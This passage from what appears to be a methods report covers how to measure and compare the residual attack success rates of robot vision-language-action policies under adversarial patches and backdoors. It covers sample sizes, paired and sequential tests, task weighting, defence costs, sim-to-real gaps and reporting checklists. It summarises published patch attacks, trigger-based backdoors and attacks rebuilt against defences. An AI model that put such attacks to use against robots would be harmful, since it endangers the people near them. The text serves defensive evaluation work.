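For attack success, ρ depends on how much the success probability p varies between scenarios. In the beta model used for repeated attempts, ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The moderately varying example (a = 1, b = 9) has a ρ of 0.09, and the strongly varying one (a = 0.1, b = 0.9) 0.5. With a ρ of 0.5, 500 runs over ten tasks would give about as much information as 20 independent runs.

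The correction is needed only for claims that go beyond the tested tasks. If a factory robot will only do those ten tasks, the variation between them is not a source of uncertainty, and all 500 runs count towards the sample size.

Runs from the same starting state can have very similar outcomes. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had two policies fold a shirt from five starting positions, with five runs from each. Both policies always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth. For the policy that succeeded in 18 of its 25 runs, these results imply a correlation ρ of between 0.57 and 0.75 among runs from the same position, so the 25 runs give only as much information as six to eight independent ones.

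The same problem affects the detection rates for the joint-sensor guard. Wang and colleagues tested 280 frames per suite, seven from each of 40 episodes. If ρ were 0.5, these would be equivalent to 70 independent frames. The 900 RoboSpoof trials are clustered too, since they involved only five models and five tasks. In HazardArena's real-robot test, two completed unsafe tasks in 500 trials would give a 95% interval of 0.05% to 1.4% if the trials were independent, but the trials covered only five tasks and provide little evidence about others.

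### Comparing two policies

Comparing two rates takes far more runs than estimating one. Testers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of runs needed for each policy is then

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and p̄ is their average. To tell 60% from 70%, testers need about 356 runs of each policy. To tell 2% from 1%, they need about 2,300 of each, because a difference of one point is so small.

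Some published differences are far too small for the test to detect, such as the 2.8-point gap between the retrained and transferred defences under rebuilt patches on the Long suite. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 5,000 runs of each policy, ten times as many as the researchers did.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues used a Bayesian method to estimate the probability that one policy is better than another. They first assumed that every success rate was equally likely, then updated that assumption with 15 successes in 18 runs for one pancake policy and 11 in 17 for another. The probability that the second policy was better was 11%. With ten times as many runs and the same success rates, it would be close to zero, so readers need the counts as well as the percentages.

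#### Matched starting states

Testers can save runs by testing both policies from the same starting states. A pair in which both policies fail, or both succeed, doesn't help to show which is better. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the first policy fails, and c the number in which only the second fails. If the policies are equally vulnerable, each of these pairs is equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test calculates

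(b − c)² / (b + c)

and treats a value above 3.84 as evidence of a difference at the 5% level. For example, 28 pairs one way and 12 the other give 6.4, which passes.

Matching reduces the number of runs more when the two policies' outcomes differ less often. With failure rates of 60% and 70%, testers need about 155 pairs if the outcomes differ in 20% of pairs, and 234 if they differ in 30%. Each pair takes two runs, so 155 pairs means 310 runs, compared with 712 for the unmatched test. If the two outcomes in a pair are unrelated, they differ in 46% of pairs, and matching does not reduce the number of runs.

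Testers cannot exactly reproduce a starting state on a real robot, but they can overlay an earlier camera image on the live one to put the objects back in place. They should also alternate between policies within a session, ideally without knowing which one is running. One of the shirt-folding policies that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, but after the laboratory was reorganised it failed all eight runs from the same starting positions. If they had tested an undefended policy before the reorganisation and a defended one after it, they might have blamed the defence for the drop in performance.

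#### Many comparisons

Some differences will appear by chance if testers make enough comparisons. Abuelsamen gives the example of 12 methods measured in seven ways, which produces 84 intervals. About four of these would miss the true value even if the testers made no mistakes.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. Four policies make six pairs, so each comparison has to meet a threshold of 0.8% instead of 5%. Telling a 60% rate from a 70% rate then takes about 550 runs of each policy instead of 356. Testers can avoid many of the extra runs by choosing one main comparison before they start and treating the rest as exploratory.

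#### Stopping early

Checking the results after every few runs and stopping once the difference becomes significant causes more false alarms with an ordinary test, because each check is another chance for one. If two policies are identical and testers check ten times at the 5% level, they will find a "significant" difference about 19% of the time.

Sequential tests allow for this. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduce one called N-SCORE, which works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The evidence X starts at 1. After each pair of runs, the test multiplies it by

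1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, and ξ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, which the test fixes before the pair is run. Testers stop and declare the new policy better if X reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, X has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the testers look.

Suppose a safe run scores 1, an unsafe run scores 0 and ξ stays at 0.5. A pair in which only the new policy is safe multiplies X by 1.5, and a pair in which only the other policy is safe multiplies it by 0.5. Eight favourable pairs with no unfavourable ones bring X to 25.6, which is enough to stop the test.

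N-SCORE can require far fewer runs than an existing sequential test that records only success or failure. In five real-robot comparisons with a limit of 500 runs in total, the existing test needed 376 runs, while N-SCORE needed 286 when the score gave partial credit for finishing some of the steps. In simulation, with a limit of 2,000 runs, the corresponding figures were 1,280 and 598.

Residual attack rates will probably benefit less, because when unsafe events are rare, most pairs are ties between two safe runs and leave X unchanged. A graded score, such as how close the arm came to a person, would provide more information per run, but it does not measure the attack rate. A defence could keep the arm further away on average without preventing the few runs in which it hits somebody.

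N-SCORE also assumes independent trials, so it needs varied scenarios rather than 50 repeats of one. Testers who stop early can't report a Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval, because both assume a fixed number of runs. They need a confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval that stays valid no matter when they stop.

### How many seeds are enough

Researchers disagree sharply about how many training seeds are needed. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that a reinforcement learning benchmark needs at least 100 seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 small environments to establish the true results, then drew smaller samples and checked how often a standard method of calculating 95% intervals missed the true result. The intervals became reliable only with between 10 and 100 seeds, depending on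 how the environments were weighted. Many influential papers used one, three or five seeds.

Few robotics laboratories could train with 100 seeds. The largest training runs by Liang and colleagues took about 80 hours on four high-end processors, so 100 seeds would take almost a year on the same machines. Jordan and colleagues accept that rigorous benchmarking often takes too much computing, and they recommend smaller experiments that test why a method works. Abuelsamen asks for only three training seeds.

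The disagreement is partly about what the seeds are for. Ranking several similar algorithms across many environments requires very precise averages. The number of seeds needed also depends on how much results vary between them, and a policy that learns by trial and error from scratch probably varies more than one fine-tuned from a large pretrained model. With a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, four seeds give an average accurate to within about 1.6 points. With the 8.3-point standard deviation from the memory example, it takes about 14 seeds to get within 5 points. Three seeds can therefore be enough to show that a defence cuts the failure rate from 90% to 20%, but not to show that it beats another defence by 3 points.

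Current practice falls short of even the modest recommendations. Of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey, 89 report tests on a real robot, and 19 of those don't give the number of trials. Among the 39 that state a number for each task or condition, the median is 15 and the most common number is 10. These papers concern robot hands, not attacks, but Snyder and colleagues put the usual range for robot manipulation at 10 to 60 trials. A large study by Toyota Research Institute set a higher standard, with 50 runs per task and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation.

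Safety studies often use a single trained policy, as the tests of SAFI did.

### Dividing a fixed number of runs

Suppose testers can afford N runs and divide them among S trained policies, K scenarios and m repeats, so that N = S × K × m. Every policy faces the same scenarios, and the testers build a fresh attack against each policy. Ignoring interactions between policies and scenarios, the variance of the measured rate is about

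σ²_policy / S + σ²_scenario / K + σ²_run / N.

Here σ_policy is the standard deviation between trained policies, each with its own attack, σ_scenario is the standard deviation between scenarios, and σ²_run is the remaining variance between repeats. The number of repeats affects only the last term, which is usually the smallest.

The next table shows several ways to divide 600 runs, assuming an average residual rate of 10% and standard deviations of 4 points between policies and 10 points between scenarios.

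| Trained policies | Scenarios | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 5.2 points |
| 1 | 600 | 1 | 4.2 points |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 60 | 2 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 60 | 1 | 2.1 points |

Spreading the same number of runs over five policies and 60 scenarios, instead of one policy and ten scenarios, cuts the error by half. Going from five policies to ten helps much less and doubles the amount of training and attack-building.

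A sensible way to plan the test is therefore:

1. **Decide what the claim covers.** For a claim about one particular policy, use only that policy and spend the runs on scenarios. For a claim about a training method, train at least three policies, and more if the first three differ widely.
2. **Build a new attack for each policy.** Building two attacks against at least one policy gives a rough idea of how much the attack seed matters.
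3. **Use as many scenarios as possible, with two repeats of each.** The second repeat shows how much outcomes vary when the scenario stays the same. Estimating ASR@k is an exception, because it takes at least k repeats per scenario.
4. **Use the same starting states for every policy and alternate between policies.** This allows a paired comparison and reduces the effect of changes in the laboratory.
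5. **Calculate the interval from scenario averages, not individual runs.** With ten scenarios, for example, take the average rate in each, divide the standard deviation of those ten averages by √10 and multiply by 2.26 to get the margin of error.

The last step treats the trained policies as fixed, so each policy's results should appear separately beside the interval. For the same reason, if only 40 runs are available on a real robot, it is better to use 20 different starting states, each run once with the attack and once without it, than to repeat one scene 20 times. The interval will still be wide, and a small test like this can reveal a serious weakness but can't establish that a residual rate is low.

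## Comparing rates across policies and tasks

Failure rates from different papers can fail to show which policy is safer, even when each rate is precise. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* reports that OpenVLA failed 12.0% of its runs on LIBERO's Long suite under a weak version of the UADA patch. In the EDPA experiment, OpenVLA failed 48.1% of Long runs with no patch. It is more likely that the two teams used differently trained versions of OpenVLA or counted failures differently than that the patch made the robot more reliable. The first paper gives no failure rate without a patch for its simulated tests, so readers can't tell which of those two differences explains the gap.

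Two rates are comparable only if they count the same outcome, allow the same number of attempts and come from judges that make similar errors. Using the same judge for both doesn't guarantee similar errors. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attacks made of meaningless text can make a chatbot give confused replies, which common judges mistake for successes. A judge could likewise mistake a robot arm's flailing for a successful attack, which would inflate that attack's measured rate.

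The mix of tasks, the strength of the attack and the setting (simulated or real) also have to match. Even then, differences in the policies' basic ability can distort the comparison.

### The mix of tasks

Suppose two teams each test one policy on easy and hard tasks, in different proportions:

| Policy | Rate on easy tasks | Rate on hard tasks | Tasks in the test | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
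| A | 10% | 60% | 20% easy, 80% hard | 50% |
| B | 15% | 65% | 80% easy, 20% hard | 25% |

B looks twice as safe as A, although it is more dangerous on both kinds of task. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The remedy is to standardise, which means applying the same weights to both policies. If rⱼ is a policy's rate on task type j and wⱼ is that type's share of the chosen mix, then

standardised rate = Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ.

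With half the weight on each type, A scores 35% and B scores 40%. Any other shared mix also puts B five points behind.

Standardising removes the distortion but doesn't add data. If each team did 100 runs, A has only 20 easy runs and B has only 20 hard ones, so the margin of error on the five-point difference is about 14 points. If one team had tested no hard tasks, no choice of weights could supply the missing results.

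Sometimes the ranking depends on the mix of tasks. The same patch study also attacked Hume, another VLA. On Spatial, OpenVLA failed 73.8% of attacked runs and Hume 86.3%. On Object, OpenVLA failed 90.7% and Hume 82.2%. For a mix of these two suites, OpenVLA has the lower overall failure rate if Spatial makes up more than about 40% of the runs, and Hume does otherwise. The weights should therefore reflect the work the robot will do. If the attacker can choose the task, the highest rate matters more than any average.

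Differences between suites can be very large. The retrained OpenVLA, for example, failed 39% of Spatial runs under EDPA but 91% of Long runs.

#### Pooled and per-task averages

A pooled average weights every run equally, while a per-task average weights every task equally, however many runs it has. The two averages are equal if every task has the same number of runs.

In RedVLA, the gap between OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT depends heavily on how scenarios are weighted. Zhang and colleagues give each group of scenarios equal weight and report rates of 64.9% for OpenVLA and 90.5% for OpenVLA-OFT, a gap of 25.6 points. Weighting every scenario equally raises the rates to about 87% and 93%, a gap of less than 7 points.

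Both averages are valid. The per-group average suits a reader who cares equally about each kind of harm, but it gives small groups, some with only 30 runs per policy, as much weight as large ones. Publishing the rate for each group lets readers apply their own weights.

### Does skill make a policy more dangerous?

OpenVLA-OFT is also much better at ordinary tasks, completing 97.1% of them compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger policies tend to be more vulnerable, and suggest that following instructions more reliably may make unsafe behaviour more likely.

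Splitting the results by type of violation shows where the gap comes from. The table averages the groups within each type equally.

| Type of violation | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| A single bad moment, such as grasping a knife | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Repeated events, such as striking the table | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| Two events in order, such as lighting a stove and then putting a book on it | 26.2% | 88.8% |

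Nearly all of the difference comes from harms that require two steps. The simplest explanation is that OpenVLA often fails before the second step. For example, it can't put a book on a lit burner if it hasn't turned on the stove. Zhang and colleagues give much the same explanation for these scenarios, noting that OpenVLA completes only 53.7% of ordinary Long tasks.

OpenVLA-OFT does no worse on the simple hazards, which is some evidence that skill itself doesn't make a policy more dangerous. This evidence is limited because both rates are close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference.

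Most of the apparent link between a policy's skill and its attack success rate (ASR) comes from OpenVLA. There is little evidence of a link among the five stronger policies. Of these, π0 had the lowest success rate on ordinary tasks, at 94.2%, but the second highest ASR, at 93.2%. The most capable, VLA-Adapter-Pro, had a lower ASR of 91.6%.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* found the opposite relationship. OpenVLA-OFT, the most capable of the four policies, had an unsafe outcome in 21% of runs, compared with 49% for ACT, the least capable. Hazard placement could explain why this result differs from RedVLA's. RedVLA places hazards where a competent arm will go, so a more capable policy is more likely to reach them. When a hazard is beside the route, a clumsy arm is more likely to hit it.

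Testers can separate skill from caution by recording how often the arm reaches the hazard at all. If every unsafe event involves reaching it,

ASR = P(reaches the hazard) × P(unsafe, given that it reaches the hazard).

Suppose one policy reaches the hazard in 40% of runs and is unsafe in 75% of those, while another always reaches it and is unsafe 30% of the time. Both have an ASR of 30%, but low skill keeps the first policy's rate down. If more training lets that policy reach the hazard every time and changes nothing else, its ASR will rise to 75%.

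#### Counting only tasks the policy can do

Another way to allow for differences in skill is to count an attack as successful only if the policy can do the task safely without it. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) does this with sets of matched scenes. In one set, a robot has to clear a desk. Removing a particular object is harmless in the safe layout, but in the trap layout that object supports something heavy, which falls. A third layout puts the heavy object nearby, where it can't fall, to check that the robot isn't just reacting to an unfamiliar scene.

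The seven models tested succeeded in 80.0% to 95.7% of the safe scenes and triggered the hazard in 78.6% to 92.9% of the trap scenes. The study's ASR is the share of all pairs in which the policy succeeded safely in the safe scene and caused the hazard in the trap scene. A policy that succeeds in 80% of safe scenes therefore can't have an ASR above 80%, even if every trap works, so weak policies can look safer than they are.

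Dividing by the number of safe successes removes this limit but introduces selection bias. Suppose half of a test's scenes are tidy and half are cluttered, and an attack works 20% of the time in tidy scenes and 60% in cluttered ones, whichever policy is running. A weak policy that succeeds only in tidy scenes gets an ASR of 20%. A strong policy that succeeds everywhere gets 40%, so it looks twice as vulnerable even though the two policies are equally vulnerable in every scene.

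Testers can correct this by comparing the policies only in scenes where both succeed without an attack. In this example, both policies then have a rate of 20%. But this comparison leaves out the cluttered scenes, where attacks work best, so testers should also report the raw rates and the share of scenes that remain.

Selection can also start before the test. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked π0 and RDT by placing a small patterned ball in the robot's workspace. They chose 13 tasks with high success rates from a simulator's 50. While computing the ball's pattern, they also skipped any task that failed without the ball. This makes the attack's effect easier to measure, but the results apply only to tasks the policies do well.

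### The cost of a defence

A defence can also change a policy's ability, so it can score better on some measures because it damages the policy. For example, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked FastWAM in *PASA-KV*. FastWAM is a world action model, a policy that bases its actions on an internal model of how scenes look and change.

Their guard limits the influence of image regions that attract unusually strong attention from the part of the model that produces actions. They tried it on all 30 layers of the network, then on only the five layers where patches had changed the robot's actions most. The table gives success rates on the Long suite, with 200 clean runs and 600 attacked runs per row.

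| Setting | Success, no attack | Success, attacked | Drop | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 93.5% | 1.3% | 92.2 points | 98.6% |
| Guard on 30 layers | 53.0% | 49.7% | 3.3 points | 6.3% |
| Guard on 5 layers | 93.5% | 87.5% | 6.0 points | 6.4% |

The guard on five layers is far better than the guard on 30 layers, because the robot succeeds much more often with it, whether or not there is an attack. The guard on 30 layers is better only when judged by the drop from its own clean success rate, and that drop is small mainly because the guard had already made the policy fail almost half the time before any attack. The two guards are practically equal in the share of success lost.

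Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring recovery against the clean rate of the undefended policy. Recovery is then 52.4% for 30 layers and 93.5% for five. If they had used each guard's own clean rate, recovery would have been 93.5% for both.

The comparison between the two guards is convincing, but it uses only fixed patches and counts task failures, not harm.

#### Plotting safety against usefulness

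A plot of the residual rate against success on ordinary tasks shows both effects of a defence. With success on the horizontal axis, the best defences are at the bottom right. A defence that is further right and lower than another is better on both measures, as the five-layer guard is here. If one is further right and the other is lower, the choice depends on how much usefulness the owner would give up for safety. A guard with an adjustable threshold produces a curve, because each setting has its own pair of rates.

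When the vertical axis measures harm, the plot should also include a robot that runs the undefended policy but is switched off in some runs, chosen at random. If it is off in half of its runs, and staying off is harmless, its success rate and unsafe rate both fall by half. Changing how often it is off gives a straight line from the undefended policy to the origin. A defence above that line has a higher unsafe rate than a randomly switched-off robot with the same success rate.

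The RedVLA guard easily passes this test. Random shutdowns would have to cancel 65% of all runs to bring ASR on familiar tasks down to the guard's 31.4%, and they would also lose 65% of the successes. The guard lowered ordinary success by only about 4 points.

Li and colleagues found that Safe Prompting, which adds a protective sentence to the robot's instructions, cut a backdoor's success rate on OpenVLA from 75% to zero, but success on ordinary tasks also fell to zero. In the stopping study, gradient ascent likewise suppressed the forbidden task but destroyed every permitted skill.

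### Attacks that suit one policy better than another

Running the same attack on two policies seems fair, but the attack may suit one of them better. Many attacks on robots began as attacks on OpenVLA. Li and colleagues tried a range of them on three VLAs, with the following average success rates on LIBERO:

| Attack | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
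| UADA, a patch | Task fails | 100% | 39.5% | Not applicable |
| TMA, a patch | Task fails | 100% | 54.7% | 24.8% |
| FreezeVLA, an altered image | Arm stays still | 95.4% | 73.3% | 59.8% |
| PGD, an altered image | Arm stays still | 17.0% | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| BadVLA, a backdoor triggered by a red mug | Task fails | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |

UADA works only on policies that choose each action from a set of bins, so it doesn't work on π0-fast, which encodes actions differently. The researchers conclude that π0-fast is the most robust of the three against altered inputs and attribute this to its action encoding. That may be right, but some of the difference could be due to a poor fit between attack and policy, since the patches come from work on OpenVLA. The backdoor, which the attacker trains into each policy separately, worked almost every time on all three.

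The failure rates in the table also depend on how capable each policy is without an attack. SpatialVLA failed 82.8% of Long runs under UADA, but versions of it with a dormant backdoor failed 77% to 86% of Long runs even when the trigger was absent. If the ordinary version does no better, the UADA patch made almost no difference.

A low failure rate can be very misleading if the attack was computed on another policy. *When Robots Obey the Patch* describes a patch computed on OpenVLA and designed to transfer to other policies. The patch cut task success to about 3% on OpenVLA, 61.5% on OpenVLA-OFT and 83.5% on π0, which succeeds 92% of the time without a patch. π0 seems more vulnerable than these figures suggest, because a different patch, VLA-Hijack, made it fail 78.8% of its runs in tests by Wang and colleagues. In *VLA-Hijack* (2026), the best older patch caused an average failure rate of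 only 37.5% on models other than the one used to compute it.

An attack's effect also depends on which cameras' images it alters. Wu and colleagues measured how much a patch changed the actions planned by Cosmos Policy, another world action model. The change was 0.33 on their scale with the patch in the main camera's images, 0.41 in the wrist camera's and 0.65 in both. Their main attack covered only the main camera, so a policy that relies more on its wrist camera would have had an advantage.

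#### Three ways to match attacks

Testers can test every policy with the same finished patch or hazard scene. This shows how well each policy resists existing attacks, but it makes policies look safer if they differ from the one the attack was built on.

Testers can instead put the same effort into attacking each policy, building a new attack for each one with the same number of steps or queries. Wu and colleagues did roughly this with three world action models. Under attack, task success fell from 92.4% to zero on FastWAM, from 92.4% to 87.2% on LingBot-VA, and from 96.8% to 89.2% on Cosmos Policy. Six older attacks also had little effect on LingBot-VA and Cosmos Policy, which suggests that their resistance is at least partly real.

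Spending equal effort on each policy still doesn't guarantee that the attacks are equally strong. LingBot-VA keeps a memory of earlier images, which the standard attack doesn't account for. Optimising a patch through that memory cut the policy's success rate from 94% to 82%, more than twice the drop under the standard attack, although much of the extra drop came from a single task.

Chance also affects how well an attack works. In one set of control attacks on FastWAM, the researchers trained a patch three times with the same starting pixels, target layers and number of steps. The policy succeeded in 127, 131 and 11 of 200 runs. With only one patch, a team could have concluded that the policy still succeeds in almost two thirds of attacked runs, or that it nearly always fails. An equal-effort comparison therefore needs several attacks per policy.

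Testers can compare policies by the highest success rate that any permitted attack has achieved against each one. This is the most relevant figure for an owner who expects a capable attacker. However, a new policy may have a low rate only because few people have tried to attack it, whereas researchers have spent years attacking OpenVLA. Testers should therefore list the attacks they tried on each policy.

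If all three comparisons favour the same policy, the ranking is fairly secure. If a policy does well only against attacks built for other policies, its advantage may disappear once somebody builds an attack for it.

### Do simulated rankings hold on real robots?

Simulated tests are much cheaper than real ones, so most residual rates come from simulators. For ordinary task success, a good simulator often ranks policies in the same order as real tests. The usual measure of this agreement is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

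*SO-101 Bench* (2026) found that five policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on a real arm. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight policies in a neural network that generates the camera images, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with a real-world leaderboard.

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get their rates wrong. *DREAM* (2026) ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, but simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones. An error that large would obscure a residual rate of 2%.

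Simulators rank policies less reliably when something disturbs the robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five policies in three simulators and on a real arm, using nine tasks and four kinds of disturbance. One of the simulators, SIMPLER, covered only seven of the tasks and had no test with new objects. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each simulator's ranking and the real one.

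| Simulator | Changed images or lighting | Changed layout | Reworded instruction | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The first column is the most relevant to adversarial patches, and its results are mediocre. Chance also has a large effect with only five policies, since a random ordering would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The real-world rankings are uncertain too, because they come from only five runs per policy, task and disturbance.

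New objects hurt the real robot most, whereas a changed layout did the most harm in the VLA-Arena simulator. A defence against layout changes would therefore look more valuable in that simulator than it is on the real robot.

Fine-tuning the policies on 10 simulated demonstrations per task improved the match between the simulator and the real robot. With 20 demonstrations, the simulator became worse at showing which disturbances mattered most, perhaps because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulator.

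#### Evidence from attacks

These studies involved no attacker. Attacks often do work on real robots, but their strength can change a great deal. Li and colleagues tested three attacks on π0-fast in both settings:

| Attack | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| TabVLA, a backdoor that opens the gripper | 94% | 20% |
| BackdoorVLA, which makes the robot do a different task | 48% | 50% |
| TMA, a printed patch | 25% | 42.5% |

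The weakest attack in simulation had a higher success rate on the real arm than the strongest did. The three rows count different outcomes, so the changes within each row are more informative than the order within a column. But TMA's increase may not be due to the attack, because its rate counts every failed task, and the backdoored policies completed only 60% of tasks on the real arm with no trigger present. If the ordinary policy was about as reliable, most of TMA's 42.5% could be failures unrelated to the attack.

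Wu and colleagues found a similar change. In simulation, FastWAM still succeeded in 81.0% of runs under the DP-Attacker attack and 71.4% under UADA. In bowl-stacking trials on a real arm, a separately trained FastWAM failed all ten trials under each attack. DRIFT, the strongest of the older attacks in simulation, did not make every real trial fail. Ten trials per attack on one task are weak evidence for how the attacks rank, but they show that an attack that looks mild in simulation can be severe on hardware. The researchers added the patches to the camera images digitally, which is easier than making a printed patch work.

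Other real-robot results are closer to the simulated ones. Yang and colleagues report that 81.4% to 82.2% of their patterned ball's effect carried over to a real two-armed robot. In the partial-observation study, a printed patch cut the real-world success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition.

Physical conditions could make attacks either less or more likely to succeed. *When Robots Obey the Patch* notes that clutter, blur and changes in perspective can weaken a patch, and that smooth motion and mechanical slack can absorb some of the policy's mistakes. But a real policy may already be close to failing because of poor lighting or imprecise control, so a weaker attack could be enough.

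Defences can also be less effective on hardware. Liu and colleagues trained a model to predict dangerous consequences and block the action. It reduced the share of traps that the robot triggered by 76.3 percentage points in simulation and by 62.9 points on real robots, which is still a large improvement. None of these studies ranks several defended policies by residual rate in both settings. A simulated ranking can therefore suggest which defences to test on a real arm, under the same attacks and from matched starting states.

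Simulators are already useful for finding situations to test. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers used a model that generates video of the robot's surroundings to search for unsafe behaviour, then reproduced examples on real hardware. The reproductions showed that the dangers were real but did not measure how often they would occur.

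## What a complete report contains

A residual rate is useful only if testers publish enough detail for a reader to interpret it and repeat the test. Existing checklists cover part of this. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask robotics researchers to report explicit success criteria, the number of runs in each condition, the test dates and the starting states. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models. It includes naming the safeguards active during the test. The table below adds the details needed to report an attack on a robot policy.

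| Item | What to state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe event | The physical outcome that counts, written down before the test | Readers mistake failed tasks for injuries |
| Judge | Who or what labelled the runs, with error rates on the defended policy | False alarms can make up most of a low rate |
| Threat model | The attacker's goal, knowledge and access | Readers can't tell which attackers the rate covers |
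| Rebuilt attack | Whether testers rebuilt the attack against the defended policy and any guard | A rate for an old attack looks like the rate for a determined attacker |
| Budget and k | Size of the change, search steps, queries and attempts per scenario | Readers compare one attempt with the best of hundreds |
| Clean rate | How often the defended policy is unsafe with no attack | Readers blame the attacker for harm the defence causes |
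| Undefended rate | The result of an equally strong attack on the original policy | Nobody can tell whether the defence helped |
| Benign success | How often the policy completes permitted tasks | A robot that never moves looks perfectly safe |
| Counts | Unsafe runs and total runs for each task, training seed and attack | An average hides a task in which the attack nearly always works |
| Interval | The range, the method and the sources of variation it covers | A chance difference looks real |
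| Stopping rule | A number of runs fixed in advance, or a named sequential test | Testers can stop when the result looks good |

The failures are also worth describing. In an example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. When the first policy failed, it usually didn't grasp the bar or dropped it too early. When the second failed, it picked up the bar every time, then moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. If the robot were carrying a glass, the first policy would be more dangerous, although the success rates are almost equal.

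In its guide *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, an international group of public AI institutes, also asks evaluators to disclose any ties to the developer.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes an arm policy to resist attacks and tests it in simulation. The laboratory and its numbers are imaginary. Its report starts with the conditions:

- Policies: versions A and B, which differ only in their training seed. Neither has a runtime guard.
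- Unsafe event: the arm drops an object from more than 5 cm or hits a dummy hand with more than 50 newtons.
- Judge: a simulator rule flags runs, and two people review every flagged run. They also checked 100 unflagged runs and found no unsafe events.
- Threat model: the attacker knows the policy's weights and the defence, and can either add one printed patch covering up to 5% of the image or move one household object.
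- Attacks: the testers rebuilt both attacks against each version, with 2,000 optimisation steps for the patch and 20 trial positions for the object. They made the patch the main attack after a pilot on other layouts.
- Runs: four tasks, ten layouts per task and five attempts per layout, for each version and condition. The testers fixed these numbers in advance.

The next table gives the number of unsafe runs out of 50 for each task.

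| Task | A, patch | B, patch | A, object | B, object | A, no attack | B, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a mug past the dummy hand | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry a kettle to a tray | 7 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Put a knife in a drawer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Put a bottle on a shelf | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 200 | 14 | 22 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 4 |

The headline rate is the residual attack success rate (ASR) for the patch, which is 36 of 400 runs, or 9.0%. The clean rate is 6 of 400, or 1.5%, so the excess is 7.5 percentage points.

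The interval has to allow for differences between layouts. Each layout had ten patch runs, five per version. In 29 of the 40 layouts, no run was unsafe. The other 11 had 9, 6, 6, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 unsafe runs. The standard deviation of the 40 layout rates is about 20 points, which gives a 95% interval of 2.7% to 15.3%. Treating all 400 runs as independent would give 6.6% to 12.2%, which is much too narrow for a claim about new layouts.

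Without the patch, the same 11 layouts had 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0 unsafe runs. Applying the same method to the differences gives an interval of 2.4 to 12.6 percentage points for the excess.

ASR@5, the share of layouts where at least one of the five attempts was unsafe, averages 24% (8 of 40 layouts for version A and 11 of 40 for version B). It would be about 38% if every layout were equally risky, so a few layouts account for most of the unsafe attempts. The patch worked most often on the kettle task, in 19 of 100 runs, so an attacker who could choose the task would pick that one.

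The report also needs the figures for the original policies. A patch built with the same budget made them behave unsafely in 248 of 400 runs (62%). The defence made the robot much safer under attack but reduced its completion rate on ordinary tasks from 88% to 82.5%.

The result supports the claim that, on these four simulated tasks, these two policies are unsafe in about 9% of runs (95% interval 2.7% to 15.3% for new layouts) when attacked using a patch rebuilt with this budget. Without an attack, the rate is 1.5%.

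### Three published defences

In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) retrained OpenVLA's visual encoder to keep the policy's attention on the gripper and the target object when a patch is in view. Their own patch attack, VASA, is designed to draw that attention away. In simulation, they tested 50 episodes of each LIBERO task and averaged the results over three runs. They also ran 2,000 trials on a real PiPER arm, with five tasks, four conditions and 100 trials of each combination.

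In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) left the policy's weights unchanged. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into separate features, to find a feature that becomes active when a patch appears. Whenever a small detector flags a patch, the guard weakens that feature. They tested π0.5 and SmolVLA on LIBERO's Long suite, with 500 runs per condition. In the main tests, a UADA patch appeared during three or ten intervals of ten frames each.

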